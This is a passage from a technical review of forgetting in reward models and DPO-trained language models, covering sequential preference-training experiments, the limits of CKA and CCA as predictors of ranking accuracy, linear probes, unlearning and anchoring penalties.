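For example, suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −55, and after training the values are −58 and −56. The difference has risen by 3, from −5 to −2, so with the study's β of 0.3 the reward margin is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The study's accuracy measure counts this pair as correct, although the model still assigns the rejected response about seven times the probability of the preferred one. An accuracy of 60% therefore means that training shifted 60% of pairs toward the preferred response relative to the original model, which scores 50% by definition.

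### Eight sequences

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with rank-32 LoRA for one pass over up to 9,000 pairs per objective. Each of the four datasets provided two objectives, which were trained in both orders. The last column gives a model's accuracy on the earlier objective when it was trained only on the later one, taken from the reversed run.

| Dataset and order | Margin on earlier objective | Accuracy on earlier objective | Later objective only |
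|---|---|---|---|
| HH: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% | 41.1% |
| HH: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% | 38.1% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% | 45.3% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 51.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% | 73.5% |
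| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% | 51.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instruction following, then honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% | 85.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% | 84.3% |

Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.7 points in five of the eight sequences. These losses are larger than sampling error would explain, even if the two checkpoints had been tested on separate pairs. The small gains on UltraFeedback could be due to chance. All runs used a single random seed.

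None of the losses meets the criterion for catastrophic forgetting. After both rounds on HH, the model trained on harmlessness first was still 20.3 points more accurate on harmlessness than the model trained only on helpfulness, so it had kept 78% of its original 25.9-point advantage. The share kept was 62% for helpfulness on HH and 85% for verbosity. It was lowest for coherence (39%) and PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness (38%).

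The final accuracies also depended surprisingly little on the order. On HH, harmlessness ended at 61.4% when it came first and 59.7% when it came last, while helpfulness ended at 55.4% and 57.8%. The largest such difference in any dataset was 3.8 points, for verbosity. The losses look more like a compromise between two objectives, which joint training might also produce, than like overwriting. If the later training had largely overwritten the earlier training, each objective should have done much better when it came last. The study has no jointly trained model to confirm the compromise explanation, and a longer second round might have favoured the later objective more.

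### Conflicting objectives

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* describes the conflict in HH as a difference in data distribution, because it found no identical pairs with opposite labels. But only 0.86% of the prompts overlapped, so such pairs were unlikely to occur. Training on harmlessness alone reduced accuracy on helpfulness to 38.1%, and training on helpfulness alone reduced accuracy on harmlessness to 41.1%. Both are well below the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that the two labelling rules favour opposite kinds of response to some extent.

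Instruction following and honesty show the clearest contrast. Training on either one raised accuracy on the other to about 85% before the model had seen any of the other's pairs, so the model had little to unlearn in the second round.

The study also compared gradients to test whether the objectives conflicted. If two objectives directly opposed each other, a step that improved one would worsen the other, and the cosine between their gradients would be clearly negative. The average cosine was between −0.007 and 0.028 in every sequence, so the study concludes that direct opposition is probably not the main cause of the losses. This is weak evidence because gradients from small batches are very noisy, which pushes the measured cosine towards zero even if the true gradients conflict.

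A second test compared the LoRA weights after the first round with the change in those weights during the second, and the two were again at right angles. But after the first round, the weights had almost the same length on every dataset, 48.8 to 49.4. LoRA normally fills one of the two matrices in each correction with random numbers at the start. This model has 224 such matrices, each with a squared length of about 32/3, so the starting values alone would have a combined length of about 48.9 (the square root of 224 × 32/3). The weights after the first round were therefore mostly random numbers, and the test reveals little about what the model had learned in that round.

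### Redistribution among pairs

The margins of individual pairs changed in both directions, which is not visible in the averages. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* measures each pair's margin as the difference in average log-probability per token between its two responses, without subtracting the original model's value. After helpfulness training on HH, the margin rose for 47.5% of harmlessness pairs and fell for the rest, so the small average decline of 0.013 came from many changes that nearly cancelled out. In the opposite order, the margin rose for only 39.3% of helpfulness pairs.

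On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward margin for helpfulness almost doubled after harmlessness training, while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. The average margin alone would not have shown this loss. For example, if the margins on three hypothetical pairs go from 0.5 each to −0.2, −0.2 and 4.0, the average rises from 0.5 to 1.2, but accuracy drops from 100% to 33%.

Margins that were already large usually changed the most. When the HH helpfulness pairs were split into four groups by first-round margin, harmlessness training lowered the average margin by 0.093 in the highest group and left it unchanged in the lowest. On UltraFeedback, the highest groups gained the most, 0.805 and 1.027. Multiplying every margin by the same factor would also change large margins the most, so the pattern may partly reflect a general shrinking or stretching of margins rather than changes in particular preferences.

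### From implicit rewards to reward heads

The finding that performance losses depend on how two objectives relate probably also applies to models with a reward head, since both kinds of training use a loss function of the same form. The sizes of the performance losses may differ.

One reason is that the second round of DPO used the model from the end of the first round as its reference. The two models are identical at the start of that round, so every pair has a reward margin of zero and a slope of 0.50, even if the model already strongly prefers the right response. This could explain why the UltraFeedback margins kept growing so much. A reward model has no reference to reset, so a new pair that it already ranks correctly with a margin of 3 has a slope of only 0.05, while one that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has a slope of 0.95. Training a reward model on a second dataset would therefore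 push less than DPO on preferences the model already shares and harder on those that contradict what it learned before.

Reward models may also forget more than DPO-trained language models, since their preferences reversed far more often in Puri and Prakash's experiments.

### Tests on models that output a score

Direct sequential tests of reward models for text are rare. Puri and Prakash's runs are among the closest, with losses of up to 5.3 points on RewardBench 2 after narrow fine-tuning, but they did not include a jointly trained model for comparison. In *COPR*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024) trained language models on three preference tasks in sequence: answering questions, summarising Reddit posts and writing positive film reviews. Separate, fixed preference models scored the results, so any forgetting took place in the language models that wrote the text. With DPO, scores on earlier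 tasks fell by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably understates forgetting without replay, because every method compared also replayed 1% of the old data.

*HPSv3++* (2026) tests sequential training on a model with a reward head, but with image preferences. The model had been trained on one dataset and was then trained on 191,466 new pairs. Accuracy on the old dataset fell from 77.6% to 76.5%, while accuracy on the new dataset rose from 67.2% to 74.7% for visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% for following the prompt. Training used gradient projection, a method for limiting forgetting that requires a batch of old data at each step. There was no run with ordinary fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have forgotten without gradient projection.

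### Robot reward functions

The clearest case of severe forgetting comes from much smaller models. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) studied robot reward functions, which score each combination of a robot's state and action. The probability that one stretch of movement is preferred to another depends on the sums of these scores. The robot then learns its behaviour by maximising these scores.

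In one simulation, a reward model had learned from 5,000 preferences to reward closing a drawer. Marta and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 200 new preferences for approaching the drawer from the right. The fine-tuned model gave high rewards only in a narrow region of the possible states and actions, and a robot trained on it could avoid the left side but fail to close the drawer. They call this catastrophic reward forgetting. It occurred even though the new labels were based on both the original task and the new style.

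Their experiments include joint training on the old and new preferences. The table gives the robots' total reward on the original task after 200 new preferences, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Joint training | FLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 2,971 ± 854 | 2,432 ± 1,012 | 3,576 ± 927 |
| Pressing a button | 210 ± 45 | 1,035 ± 339 | 1,044 ± 449 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 393 ± 78 | 952 ± 234 | 1,134 ± 449 |

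For the button tasks, joint training preserved far more of the original performance than fine-tuning did, which is good evidence of forgetting. "Catastrophic" seems fair for the simpler task, where fine-tuning left about a fifth of the performance that joint training achieved. The drawer task, which Marta and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, is less convincing because joint training did no better than fine-tuning. Joint training also changed the reward function almost as much. On a distance measure that ignores changes with no effect on the best behaviour, the jointly trained reward was 0.311 from the original and the fine-tuned reward was 0.327.

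More preferences reduced the damage. With 400 instead of 200, fine-tuning reached 1,290 on the simpler button task, compared with 1,638 for joint training.

FLoRA freezes the original reward model and trains only rank-16 LoRA corrections. In a test where a real four-legged robot had to follow a person, the robot succeeded in 65% of 20 trials with FLoRA, compared with 10% after ordinary fine-tuning. Giving the corrections more weight improved the new style but reduced performance on the original task. Marta and colleagues warn that LoRA may be insufficient if the reward has to change a lot.

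These reward models have three hidden layers of 256 units and no language pretraining. A few hundred preferences covering a small part of the possible states can therefore change the scores of almost all other states. Language reward models start with much broader knowledge, and the robot experiments cannot rule out either a loss of 0.2 percentage points or a loss of four-fifths of performance for them.

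### Retraining in repeated RLHF

Developers often run RLHF in rounds, collecting new preferences on the current language model's responses each time. They need a new reward model because the language model's responses gradually diverge from those in the old preference data.

A reward model trained only on the newest round of preferences could forget what it learned from earlier rounds, but developers can also train on older data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways of combining the rounds, including reusing all earlier preferences and sampling from every round to keep the training set the same size. Reusing all the preferences should make it harder for the language model to get high scores without improving.

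*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the language model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The preference models start from the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model and train on consolidated preference data. A reward model that starts each round from a general language model, instead of the previous round's reward model, has no earlier preferences to forget. It could still do badly on older kinds of responses if developers left out the older data, but that would be a transfer gap rather than forgetting.

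Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a reward model trained in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality examples and then on about 350,000 better ones. The peak learning rate in the second stage was less than a tenth of that in the first. The final model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, but that score alone cannot show what the second stage changed. The report mentions a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models saw the same data twice, which it attributes to memorisation. Researchers who train on datasets in sequence, with several passes through each, could mistake this effect for forgetting.

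Developers who already keep their preference data in batches could test for forgetting with fairly little extra work. They would continue training the previous round's reward model on only the newest batch, then compare its accuracy on held-out pairs from every earlier batch with that of the model trained on all the data.

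## Why the same similarity score can go with different preferences

A reward model's accuracy depends on which of two responses it scores higher, while CKA and CCA compare its activations across a whole set of texts. A short calculation shows how accuracy is related to these similarity scores.

### From movement to margins

Let D be the activation of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, both at the scored token. The margin is w · D, where w is the reward head. Suppose further training moves the preferred response's activation by Δh₁ and the rejected one's by Δh₂, while the head stays fixed. D then changes by ΔD = Δh₁ − Δh₂, and

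new margin = w · (D + ΔD) = old margin + w · ΔD

A correctly ranked pair flips only if w · ΔD is negative and larger in size than the old margin. If both activations move by the same amount in the same direction, ΔD is zero and the margin does not change, however far they move.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of a dot product to the product of the two vectors' lengths, so |w · ΔD| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖ΔD‖. A correctly ranked pair is therefore certain to keep its order if

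‖ΔD‖ < old margin / ‖w‖

The invented head (0.5, −1, 2) has length 2.29. For a pair with a margin of 0.8, the safe distance is 0.8 / 2.29 = 0.35.

| ΔD | Length | Change in margin | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.05, 0.10, −0.20) | 0.23 | −0.53 | 0.28 |
| (−0.08, 0.16, −0.32) | 0.37 | −0.84 | −0.04 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 4.47 | 0 | 0.80 |

The first movement is within the safe distance, so it cannot flip the pair. The second is slightly longer and points directly against the head, so the pair flips. The third is twelve times as long as the second but at right angles to the head, so it has no effect. Beyond the safe distance, whether the pair flips depends on the movement's direction as well as its length.

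The safe distance shrinks with the margin. In Puri and Prakash's original Llama reward model, the average margin between sound and harmful advice was 37.1 and the head had a length of 0.992. The safe distance for an average pair was therefore 37.4, about a quarter of the length of the activations. After politeness training, the average margin was 3.0 and the safe distance was about 2% of the activations' length. A second round of training could therefore put an average pair at risk with a twelfth of the movement needed in the original model.

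Direction matters more as the number of dimensions grows. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a movement in a random direction typically has only 1/64 of its length along the head, so it would have to be about 64 times the safe distance before it could change the ranking. Preference training is more likely to change the ranking than random movement is, because its gradient at the scored token points along the head.

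If the head also changes, by Δw, the new margin has two more terms:

new margin = old margin + w · ΔD + Δw · D + Δw · ΔD

When the language model is frozen, only Δw · D remains, so a reward model can forget even when its representations don't change. The terms can also cancel. If training rotated the activations and the head together, every margin would stay the same.

You can calculate these margin changes without knowing which response people preferred, by scoring both responses in each pair with both checkpoints. The scores also show how many pairs the checkpoints order differently. If they order 6% of pairs differently, accuracy across all the pairs cannot have risen or fallen by more than 6 points. CKA also needs no labels, but it does not limit how much accuracy can have changed.

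### Identical similarity, reversed rankings

Suppose training changes the sign of every activation, so that h becomes −h, and leaves the head unchanged. CKA compares the dot products between texts' activations, which stay the same because (−h₁) · (−h₂) = h₁ · h₂, so the score is exactly 1. CCA also gives 1, since a change of sign is an invertible linear map. But every margin changes sign too, so a model that ranked 80% of pairs correctly now ranks 20% correctly, assuming no ties.

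A less drastic change can produce the same reversal. Reflecting the activations along the head's direction, while leaving everything at right angles to it untouched, changes the sign of every score. It also preserves all dot products between texts, so CKA is again 1. In Puri and Prakash's original Llama model, this would turn the activations for an average sound answer by about 24° and those for an average harmful answer by about 6°.

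### Low similarity, unchanged rankings

For the opposite case, suppose the activations at first vary only along the head's direction, with a variance of 1. Training adds a component at right angles to the head, with a variance of 3 and no correlation with the original one. This component might represent the language of the text, for instance. Per text, the only non-zero entry in YᵀX is 1, the norm of XᵀX is 1, and the norm of YᵀY is √(1² + 3²) = √10. This gives

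CKA = 1² / (1 × √10) = 0.32

The new component doesn't affect the head's output, so all scores, margins and rankings stay the same. If the original variance had been spread evenly over ten directions, and the new component still had three times the total original variance, CKA would fall to about 0.10.

Even a new component that lies along the head's weight vector can leave the preference unchanged. If it has the same value for both responses to a prompt, it shifts both scores equally, so the margin between them stays the same.

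| Change in activations, head fixed | Linear CKA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sign reversed | 1.00 | 80% | 20% |
| Reflected along the head | 1.00 | 80% | 20% |
| New component that the head ignores | 0.32 | 80% | 80% |
| New component shared by both responses | 0.25 | 80% | 80% |

These constructions show that no formula can convert a CKA score into a change in accuracy, but they don't show what ordinary training does. A milder case occurred in Puri and Prakash's Llama model, where politeness training and harmful financial training left the same 4° angle between sound and harmful answers but produced very different rankings. CKA could still be a useful statistical guide if such cases are rare.

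### Tests of CKA on trained networks

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed that a similarity measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that do not. They tested the first requirement on BERT, an early language model, by deleting the principal components of a layer's activations one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two networks trained from different random starting weights.

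In the last layer, CKA did not reach this threshold until 97% of the components had been removed. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%).

The formula for CKA explains this insensitivity. If λ stands for the variance along each principal component, deleting some components gives

CKA = √(sum of λ² over the remaining components / sum of λ² over all components)

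CKA squares the variances, so it depends mostly on the largest components. Suppose one component has a variance of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. Deleting the hundred small components removes half of the total variance. The CKA between the original and reduced representations is still √(100 / 101) = 0.995, even though a reward head that relied only on the deleted components would lose all the information it used.

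Kornblith and colleagues defend emphasizing large components. This emphasis helps match layers across networks, but it is less helpful for determining whether a particular network can still rank a pair of responses.

PWCCA detected the deletions earlier, when about 55% of components were gone, but it failed the other requirement. It rated the seventh layer of a BERT model as more similar to every other layer of that model than to the seventh layer of a BERT model trained from different starting weights. Ding and colleagues had more success with the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. It detected the deletions when about 85% of components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 70%. The researchers then ranked many networks and layers by their distance from the most accurate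 one and compared this ranking with the differences in accuracy. Procrustes did consistently well, but in one set of tests on unfamiliar data, none of the measures did better than chance.

Later evidence is mixed. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* found few studies that relate similarity measures to behaviour. In some, CKA tracked behaviour better than CCA, while other measures did better than both. The survey also describes an experiment in which researchers altered several layers of a network to produce CKA scores chosen in advance, with almost no effect on the network's behaviour.

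Other comparisons favour CKA. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had vision models choose the odd one out among images, and found that pairs of models with higher CKA almost always agreed more often. But these choices came from similarities between activations, which CKA also compares, so some correlation with CKA was to be expected. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between CKA and how language models behave when they interact. Its main score averages CKA over every combination of layers in two models, so a change confined to the scored token would barely affect it.

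A theoretical result helps reconcile these findings. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Harvey and colleagues showing that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks (the weights that turn activations into an answer) agree on average over many possible tasks. A reward model has only one readout, so CKA can be a fair guide to the general similarity of two reward models and still be wrong about that readout.

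Chan and colleagues also fitted a probe to one model's activations and applied it unchanged to those of a fine-tuned version. A probe for news topics transferred better after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers than after supervised fine-tuning. CKA showed the same pattern, staying high after reinforcement learning and dropping after supervised fine-tuning. Chan and colleagues still warn against treating CKA as a direct measure of whether two models can do the same tasks.

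### Refitting the readout

Fitting linear probes before and after the later training can help distinguish a mismatched head from a loss of information. For preference data, each probe is a new vector v, fitted to one dataset's labelled pairs so that v · D is positive for as many pairs as possible.

If all signs were reversed, observed accuracy would fall from 80% to 20%, but no information would be lost, because a new probe would learn −w and return to 80%. If training instead made the activations of the two responses identical, no probe could do better than chance.

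*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* makes this argument for image classifiers with a separate output head for each task. Shuffling the order of the features that enter the heads would ruin accuracy on every old task, even though the features would be as useful as before. In one of its 2022 experiments, which used small networks, a network learned five classes of images and then five others, and its observed accuracy on the first five fell from 85% to 63%. Refitting the classifier reduced the loss to 5.7 points, so about three quarters of the apparent forgetting was a mismatch between the old head and the new activations.

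*Probing Representation Forgetting* compares its probe results with CKA scores that Ramasesh and colleagues had measured in the same setting. ResNet and VGG are two common designs for image classifiers, and blocks with higher numbers are closer to the output.

| Network and block | Probe before | Probe after | Change | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| VGG, block 1 | 73.6% | 72.5% | −1.1 | 0.93 |
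| VGG, block 3 | 81.5% | 75.5% | −6.1 | 0.66 |
| ResNet, block 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| ResNet, block 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |

Within each network, the blocks with lower CKA generally lost more, but CKA predicts losses poorly across networks. A CKA of 0.93 went with a small gain in one network and a small loss in the other, and block 4 of the ResNet lost far less than block 3 of the VGG despite a much lower score. Most of the differences of about one point may be due to chance.

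Observed accuracy and probe accuracy can also lead to different conclusions about model size. In a sequence of ten tasks, making a network four times as wide raised its final observed accuracy on the first task only from 20.8% to 21.2%. Probe accuracy rose from 64.8% to 70.5%, so the wider network had kept more information that its old head could not use.

A probe with 4,096 dimensions and fewer than 8,192 training pairs can usually fit even random labels perfectly, so only held-out accuracy is informative. Both probes need the same pairs and the same safeguards against overfitting. High held-out accuracy doesn't prove that the information came from the earlier preference training, because the probe may be using features that the pretrained model already had.

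### When a model is meant to forget

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training data, has a control for that last problem. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) made image classifiers forget one of ten classes and compared them with networks retrained from scratch without it. They then fitted probes using the labels of all ten classes. The table omits two methods that badly damaged accuracy on the other nine classes. Its CKA scores compare each model with the retrained networks on images of the forgotten class.

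| Model | Output accuracy on the class | Probe accuracy on the class | CKA with retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.63 |

Four methods reduced output accuracy to almost zero, but a probe could still identify 70% to 83% of the images. On the retrained network, a probe could identify 45% using general visual features, far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Without this control, a reader might take the 46% for SCRUB as evidence of incomplete forgetting.

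CKA does not match the probe results here either. Amnesiac and SSD differ by only 4.5 points in probe accuracy, but their CKA scores are 0.09 and 0.60. SCRUB has nearly the same probe accuracy as the retrained network but a much lower CKA score.

Yong and colleagues also trained the models again on a few images of the forgotten class. SSD returned to 90% accuracy on the class in 25 to 35 passes and POUR-D in 15 to 16, while the retrained networks that reached 90% took 44 to 48. Amnesiac did not reach 90% in any of three attempts, despite its high probe accuracy. Information that a probe can find is therefore not always easy for the network to use again.

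Two models can provably give identical outputs even when some of their internal activations differ by a vector that doesn't affect the output head's result. Reward models have much more room for such differences than classifiers. A head for ten classes can depend on up to ten directions, but a reward head depends on only one. In a typical model with 8 billion parameters, the other 4,095 directions don't affect the reward.

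### Probes fitted to HelpSteer3 labels

Similarity to the pretrained model does not guarantee useful information about preferences, so Le and colleagues added probes to their CKA and CCA measurements. They used three Llama students trained on HelpSteer3. One was trained on the teacher's labels in the ordinary way, one with the extra loss for confident predictions, and one with the method that kept its activations close to those of the pretrained model. They froze each student, fitted a probe to it using HelpSteer3's original labels, and tested the probe on all three helpfulness datasets without refitting it. The table gives each probe's accuracy, followed by that of the student's own reward head.

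| Student's training | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.07% / 75.74% | 55.06% / 54.42% | 69.33% / 68.69% |
| Confident predictions | 70.19% / 71.91% | 58.96% / 61.02% | 70.05% / 71.53% |
| Close to pretrained activations | 75.19% / 77.60% | 59.95% / 61.15% | 70.25% / 71.82% |

The third student had the best probe results on every dataset. It beat ordinary training by 4.12 points on HelpSteer3, 4.89 on Anthropic Helpful and 0.92 on UltraFeedback, though the UltraFeedback gain could easily be chance.

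On HelpSteer3, however, all three probes did worse than the heads, by 1.7 to 4.7 points. This is odd because a reward head is a linear readout of the final activation, so a well-fitted probe trained on the same activations, with original labels instead of a weaker model's, should do at least about as well. The probes may have overfitted, or they may have used activations from other tokens or layers, which the description does not specify. Either way, the activations probably contain more information than the probes' accuracy suggests.

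A probe fitted to HelpSteer3 labels learns the direction that best separates preferred from rejected responses in that dataset, and a different direction may be the right one for Anthropic Helpful. The low figures for Anthropic Helpful therefore do not show that training on HelpSteer3 destroyed information about it. The experiment with linear heads on one frozen Llama model produced gaps of up to 8.2 points for a similar reason, even though all the heads used identical activations.

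### A probe for the target dataset

To find out whether information about the target survives, researchers would have to fit the probe to the target's own labels. For Anthropic Helpful, they would freeze the model trained on HelpSteer3, fit a probe to Anthropic Helpful's training pairs and test the probe on the held-out pairs. Repeating this with the pretrained model would provide the missing baseline.

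The head trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful, and the model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.64%. Between these two figures, the probes could give three clearly different results:

- If both probes reach about 72%, the information was there before training and is still there. The head trained on HelpSteer3 simply uses the wrong direction for this dataset.
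- If the probe reaches 72% on the pretrained model but only 61% on the fine-tuned one, training on HelpSteer3 removed information or made it inaccessible to a linear readout.
- If both probes reach only 61%, the pretrained model did not offer the information in a linear form, and training on Anthropic Helpful itself must have made it accessible. The transfer gap would then reflect something that HelpSteer3 failed to teach.

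The choice of token could affect the baseline. Pretraining doesn't train the model to encode an assessment of the whole response at the scored token, so a probe there might underestimate what the pretrained model encodes about response quality. Fitting additional probes to activations averaged over the response, and to earlier layers, would guard against this.

Researchers could also study forgetting by fitting a probe before the model trains on the second dataset, then applying it unchanged to the model's activations afterwards. If the original probe fails but one refitted to the first dataset's labels succeeds, the information has moved to a different direction, and a developer could recover most of the lost accuracy by retraining only the head on a sample of the old pairs.

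## Whether the size of the change predicts the loss of accuracy

Constructed cases such as a reversed sign show that no formula converts a similarity score into accuracy. In ordinary training, larger changes could still tend to come with larger losses. There are three separate claims here, and each needs its own test:

- **Association.** Reward models whose activations changed more also lost more accuracy. Testing this means measuring both quantities in many models and correlating them.
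- **Forecast.** A rule fitted to some datasets predicts the loss on others. Testing this means withholding whole datasets while fitting the rule.
- **Cause.** The change produces the loss. Testing this means making the change smaller while leaving the rest of the training alone.

The size of the change in activations can predict the loss of accuracy without causing it. For example, a higher learning rate moves activations further and may also make a model overfit, so the change and the loss of accuracy would rise together. It is also possible that the change causes every error but its total size predicts errors poorly, because only the part along the direction of the reward head's weights affects the scores.

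### Distance and accuracy in Llama reward models

Le and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reward models. They trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer3 in several ways and measured how far each version moved from the pretrained model. Some versions had an anchoring penalty, which discourages the activations from changing and is stronger when its coefficient is larger.

The shortfall in this table is measured from 72.64%, the accuracy of the Llama model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself.

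| Training on HelpSteer3 | Distance from pretrained model | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Accuracy on Anthropic Helpful | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong anchoring (10⁻²) | Smallest | 76.61% | 58.21% | 14.43 |
| Medium anchoring (10⁻³) | Presumably in between | 76.72% | 60.06% | 12.58 |
| Weak anchoring (10⁻⁴) | Moderate | 77.60% | 61.15% | 11.49 |
| Ordinary | Larger | 75.74% | 54.42% | 18.22 |
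| Confident predictions | Generally larger | 71.91% | 61.02% | 11.62 |

Among the anchored models, those whose activations moved further were more accurate. Ordinary training presumably moved the activations further still, but its accuracy was 6.73 points lower than with weak anchoring. Le and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of movement works best. They tried only three penalty coefficients, and the weakest gave the best results, so an even weaker penalty might do better.

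The model trained to make confident predictions does not fit this account well. Anchoring "generally" reduced the distance compared with both unanchored methods, so there may be exceptions at particular layers or on particular datasets. But if the confident model moved further than the weakly anchored one, the extra movement barely reduced its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful. Its accuracy was 5.69 points lower on HelpSteer3, the dataset it was trained on.

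The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels, without anchoring, scored 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. Three quite different kinds of training therefore produced about 61% accuracy, and only ordinary training on the smaller model's labels produced lower accuracy. That model's low accuracy may have more to do with how it learned from those labels than with how far its activations moved.

### Other targets and the Qwen models

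Le and colleagues measured distances only for Llama, but a stronger penalty should also keep Qwen's activations closer to their starting point. If so, each column of this table runs from the least movement to the most:

| Training | Llama, HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback | Qwen, UltraFeedback to Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3 |
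|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong anchoring | 70.22% | 54.31% | 71.31% | 60.55% | 69.73% |
| Weak anchoring | 71.82% | 56.82% | 72.11% | 65.22% | 70.49% |
| Ordinary | 68.69% | 59.39% | 67.59% | 63.46% | 70.82% |

Three of the columns peak at weak anchoring, as the Llama results on Anthropic Helpful do. The last column is nearly flat, with differences well within sampling error for 915 test pairs.

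The most informative comparison is between two Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, one with weak anchoring and one with ordinary training. The ordinarily trained model was 2.57 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful but 4.52 points less accurate on UltraFeedback. A distance measured once per model, for example on HelpSteer3 texts or Wikipedia paragraphs, cannot predict both the gain and the loss. Distances measured separately on each target's texts might do better.

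### A series with known distances

Le and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the relative distance in weights is known exactly. They took models after ordinary training and scaled the LoRA update down towards zero. At 25%, the weights are a quarter as far from the pretrained model as after the full update. The accuracies below follow from the gains that they report over the small teacher models:

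| Share of the update | Llama, HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful | Llama, HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback | Qwen, HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful | Qwen, HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback | Llama, RAIL to Anthropic Harmless | Llama, RAIL to PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.66% | 48.50% | 53.69% | 50.93% | 55.00% | 60.47% |
| 50% | 56.69% | 53.88% | 54.92% | 58.91% | 66.14% | 91.73% |
| 75% | 57.08% | 69.21% | 55.43% | 67.30% | 70.56% | 94.42% |
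| 100% | 54.42% | 68.69% | 59.39% | 67.59% | 71.06% | 95.66% |

In four of the six columns, accuracy rises up to the full update. In the two Llama columns for HelpSteer3, it peaks at 75% of the update, although the drop on UltraFeedback is only half a point. The smallest update gives the worst accuracy almost everywhere, often close to guessing, probably because the head learned to use the activations of the fully updated network and fits the scaled-down ones badly.

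Distance from the pretrained model therefore reflects both learning to judge responses at all, which helps on every target, and learning patterns specific to the source, which may hurt. So more change can't always mean more loss of accuracy over the whole range.

### Why a few checkpoints are not enough

The non-monotonic pattern on Anthropic Helpful is probably real. Strong and weak anchoring differ there by 2.94 points, slightly more than the ±2.8-point margin of error the difference would have if each model had been tested on a separate set of 2,332 pairs. Both models scored the same pairs, so the true margin is probably smaller.

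The sign of the correlation between distance and accuracy depends on which versions the researchers trained. Ranking the four versions from strong anchoring to ordinary training by presumed distance gives a rank correlation of −0.2. Leaving out only ordinary training gives +1, and leaving out only strong anchoring gives −0.5. Adding the confident model to all four gives −0.1 if it moved less than the ordinary one and +0.2 if it moved more.

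With only four models, even a perfect match between the order of distance and the order of accuracy would be weak evidence, because it would occur by chance one time in twelve. The models can fall into 24 orders of accuracy, and two of these match the order of distance perfectly, one with accuracy rising as distance increases and one with it falling. More random seeds would make each accuracy estimate more precise, but they would not add a new source or target.

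### Image classifiers with frozen and stabilised layers

Experiments on image classifiers provide better causal evidence, though for a different kind of model. Ramasesh and colleagues reset the layers near the output, which recovered much of the lost accuracy. They also froze the layers nearest the input while the network trained on a second task, which hardly affected how well it learned that task.

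They then tested two methods that reduce forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights, and a replay buffer mixes stored examples from the first task into the second. Strengthening either method reduced forgetting and raised CKA, most of all in the layers near the output. This fits the claim that changes in those layers cause forgetting, but both methods also affect what the network learns, so higher CKA may only be a sign that they worked. A third method, weight orthogonalisation, allowed arbitrarily large changes in the same layers, so keeping these layers stable is not the only way to prevent forgetting.

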